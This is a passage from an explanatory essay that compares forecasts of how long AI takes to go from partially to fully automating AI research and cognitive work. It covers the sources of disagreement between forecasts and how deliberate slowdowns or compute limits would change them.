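| Davidson, simulation, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 100% | 2.9 years | 0.8–12.5 years | Full automation by 2100 |
| Davidson, simulation, 2023 | 20% of tasks in AI software and hardware research | 100% | 4.3 years | 1.6–14.6 years | Full automation by 2100 |
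| Davidson, own judgment, 2023 | 20% of tasks in AI software and hardware research | 100% | 5 years | 1–25 years | No unusually large effort to slow down |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 months | 0–11 months | Start in March 2027, fixed training compute |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years | Start in March 2027, fixed training compute |
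| AI Futures Project, Lifland's judgment, 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1–3 years | 30% under 1 year, 40% over 3 | Growing compute |
| Kokotajlo, implied by 2026 estimates | AI doubles coding output, August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2.3 years | None given | Progress as fast as technically feasible, for the coding stage |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation | One year later | About 4 years of progress, calculated from central inputs | None calculated | No growth in compute |
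| METR, 2026 | 25–50% of AI research automated | 99% | 6.5–7 years | Most simulations end by the early to mid-2030s | Set paths for staff and compute |

The ranges given in years or months cover the middle 80% of outcomes. Davidson's forecast for research tasks, METR's forecast, and the one implied by Kokotajlo's estimates are fairly comparable, because all three start with AI doing a modest part of the research and end at or near full automation. Their central estimates range from about two to seven years, and METR's would be somewhat longer if it started at 20% automation. Extrapolating time horizons gave a shorter interval of 1.7 years, but only under the doubtful assumption that little research consists of long tasks.

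Other forecasts end at superintelligence. Lifland's December 2025 judgment is comparable to the 2025 takeoff forecast, but his interval begins somewhat earlier because it starts with an automated coder, a slightly weaker system than a superhuman coder. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months for a tenfold rise in the pace and Davidson and Houlden's estimate both cover only the period after full automation, so both are consistent with a partial-automation interval of several years.

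### What makes the lengths differ

The comparable forecasts differ most in how much AI has to improve, and so in how hard the last tasks are. METR assumes that software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold, almost the same as the present rates used above to update Davidson's model. But with METR's middle values, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about two million times as much effective compute, whereas Davidson's central guess for going from 20% to 100% is 10,000 times. At a constant 13-fold a year, the larger increase would take 5.7 years and the smaller one 3.6.

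In METR's model, the last tasks account for much of that gap. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the effective compute required by about 900, and going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it again by about 700. Requiring 99.9% would therefore add more than two and a half years to a forecast at the starting pace, although AI's help would shorten that time.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing some software tasks that would take people months or years. Because those tasks are easy to check, such results can justify forecasting an earlier start to the interval without moving the forecast end earlier by as much.

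The 2025 takeoff forecast depends most on the speed-ups it assumes. Halving all of them would double the predicted length of the takeoff, and nobody has yet observed AI close to the later milestones. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has so far made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, well below the fivefold speed-up the forecast assumes for a superhuman coder.

Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project says this rate is the biggest reason Kokotajlo and Lifland differ about what happens after an automated coder is developed. In August, Kokotajlo put the rate at 3. Lifland put it at 2.3, after raising his estimate because of evidence from a forthcoming test of research taste.

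The returns to research, r, matter most in forecasts that continue past full automation, when AI supplies nearly all the labour, but they also matter before then. In METR's model, raising β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, to 0.9 moves the median forecast for 99% automation to 2034. The division of AI research between labour and computing power has little effect in this model, because both inputs grow quickly.

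Compute growth matters most when the software loop is weak. METR assumes that compute growth slows after 2029, which lengthens any interval that lasts into the 2030s. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in the 2026 updates, instead shortens long intervals, because the August model ignores any AI-driven boom in chip production. He caps each simulated interval, from automated coder to AI at top-expert level, at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. In a quarter of simulations he also imposes a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the model leaves out. These limits are guesses, but he states them explicitly, whereas other forecasters often make such adjustments informally.

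### Reasons to expect a long interval, or none

Several of these forecasters take a long interval seriously. Davidson gave a 10% chance that going from 20% to 100% of research tasks would take more than 25 years, and Lifland gave a 40% chance that superintelligence would come more than three years after an automated coder. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the acceleration fades and developers need more chips to reach superintelligence. Ord's judgment that AI improving itself will probably not cause an intelligence explosion is also consistent with a long interval, although he gave no length.

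One economic argument for a long interval is that the first AI able to replace a human researcher may cost more than the researcher does. Even if it cost the same, a company that already divides its budget sensibly between staff and chips would gain little from using AI in place of staff. Research would then speed up only as AI became cheaper, not as soon as full automation was possible.

This argument makes an immediate jump less likely, but it supports a long interval only if AI costs fall slowly. So far they have fallen fast. In the research Chan and colleagues cite, the cost of a given level of ability fell by a factor of at least nine a year. At that rate, AI that cost ten times as much as a researcher would cost the same as the researcher in little more than a year.

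Another argument for a long interval is that a model trained with ten times as much effective compute is often only moderately better than its predecessor. Recent leaps may also have depended on opportunities that developers can use only once, such as teaching models to reason step by step. If automating the last research tasks requires many more such leaps, AI could remain a very useful assistant for a decade or more.

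Davidson gives a good reason to doubt an interval of several decades. AI that could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output would attract huge investment and speed up its own development. Human-level AI would then remain decades away only if it were extraordinarily hard to train. This argument is weaker against an interval of ten years, which is well within his own range.

The interval might also never end. At least a tenth of Davidson's simulations did not reach full automation by 2100. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050.

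### Whether an early start means a short interval

In Davidson's model, the interval starts early and is short if human-level AI is easy to train. The gap between partial and full automation is then small, because it cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to human-level AI. Developers could also cross a small gap quickly by using a bigger share of the world's existing chips for one training run, without waiting for factories to make more.

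Davidson tested this by lowering the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000. The median date for full automation of the economy's cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median interval fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. The interval for research tasks shrank by only about seven months, from 4.3 years to 3.7.

The AI Futures Model shows the same tendency. In 17% of all its simulations, the time AI's speed-up of research took to double shrank at least as quickly as in the 2025 takeoff forecast. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the share was 35%. The share is higher partly because AI that greatly speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives tends to do so afterwards too, and partly because the forecasters assumed that coding skill and research taste improve together.

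Kokotajlo doubts that the relationship holds. If takeoff started later, companies would have accumulated far more chips, and the first methods to automate coding might use computing power very inefficiently. AI systems doing research could then find ways to use much less computing power while running on an enormous stock of hardware, which would make a late takeoff extremely fast.

An early start can also lengthen the interval if it comes from useful but limited AI. Suppose AI takes over routine coding two years earlier than expected, but choosing good experiments remains as hard as before. The interval then starts two years earlier. Full automation, which ends it, also arrives earlier because better coding speeds up research somewhat, but perhaps by only six months. The interval is therefore a year and a half longer.

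An early start would point to a shorter interval if it came from surprisingly fast progress at every research task, but to a longer one if it came from fast progress at coding alone.

### Length as a choice

Governments and companies can deliberately lengthen the interval, but most of these forecasts leave that out. Davidson allowed for normal testing and gradual release but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. The METR author expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

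Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Since then, its forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies might intervene, a reader who treats these forecasts as plain predictions will expect too short an interval.

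Limits on computing power could have a large effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.5 years without AI's help. If an international agreement stopped the growth in training compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, crossing it would take 8.4 years. It could take longer, since researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments than they expected, or much less time if AI kept speeding up work on algorithms.

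AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is one of the more detailed calls in 2026 to pace AI development. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do, and AI Futures Project calls it the least bad plan it knows of. The delay would give researchers time to work on making AI safe and countries time to share its benefits. World output might double every year even with this slowdown, so a longer interval in AI research could still bring rapid economic change.

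Short training pauses, like those of 2026, have a much smaller effect. If the leading company stopped all research for two weeks during a two-year interval, the interval would grow by about 2%. The industry's interval might not grow at all, since a close rival could use those weeks to catch up. A pause could matter more if it led to lasting changes, such as a requirement to test each new model before using it in research.

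Deliberate slowing also makes forecasts harder to score. If someone predicts two years at full speed and governments then restrict training, an interval of six years does not show that the forecast was wrong. Forecasters could avoid this by giving separate forecasts for full speed and for restrictions, along with the probability of restrictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of full automation within two years at full speed, a 5% chance under restrictions, and a 30% chance that governments impose restrictions. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%, or 29.5%. A government could use the 40% figure when deciding whether to intervene, and other organisations could plan around the overall 29.5%.
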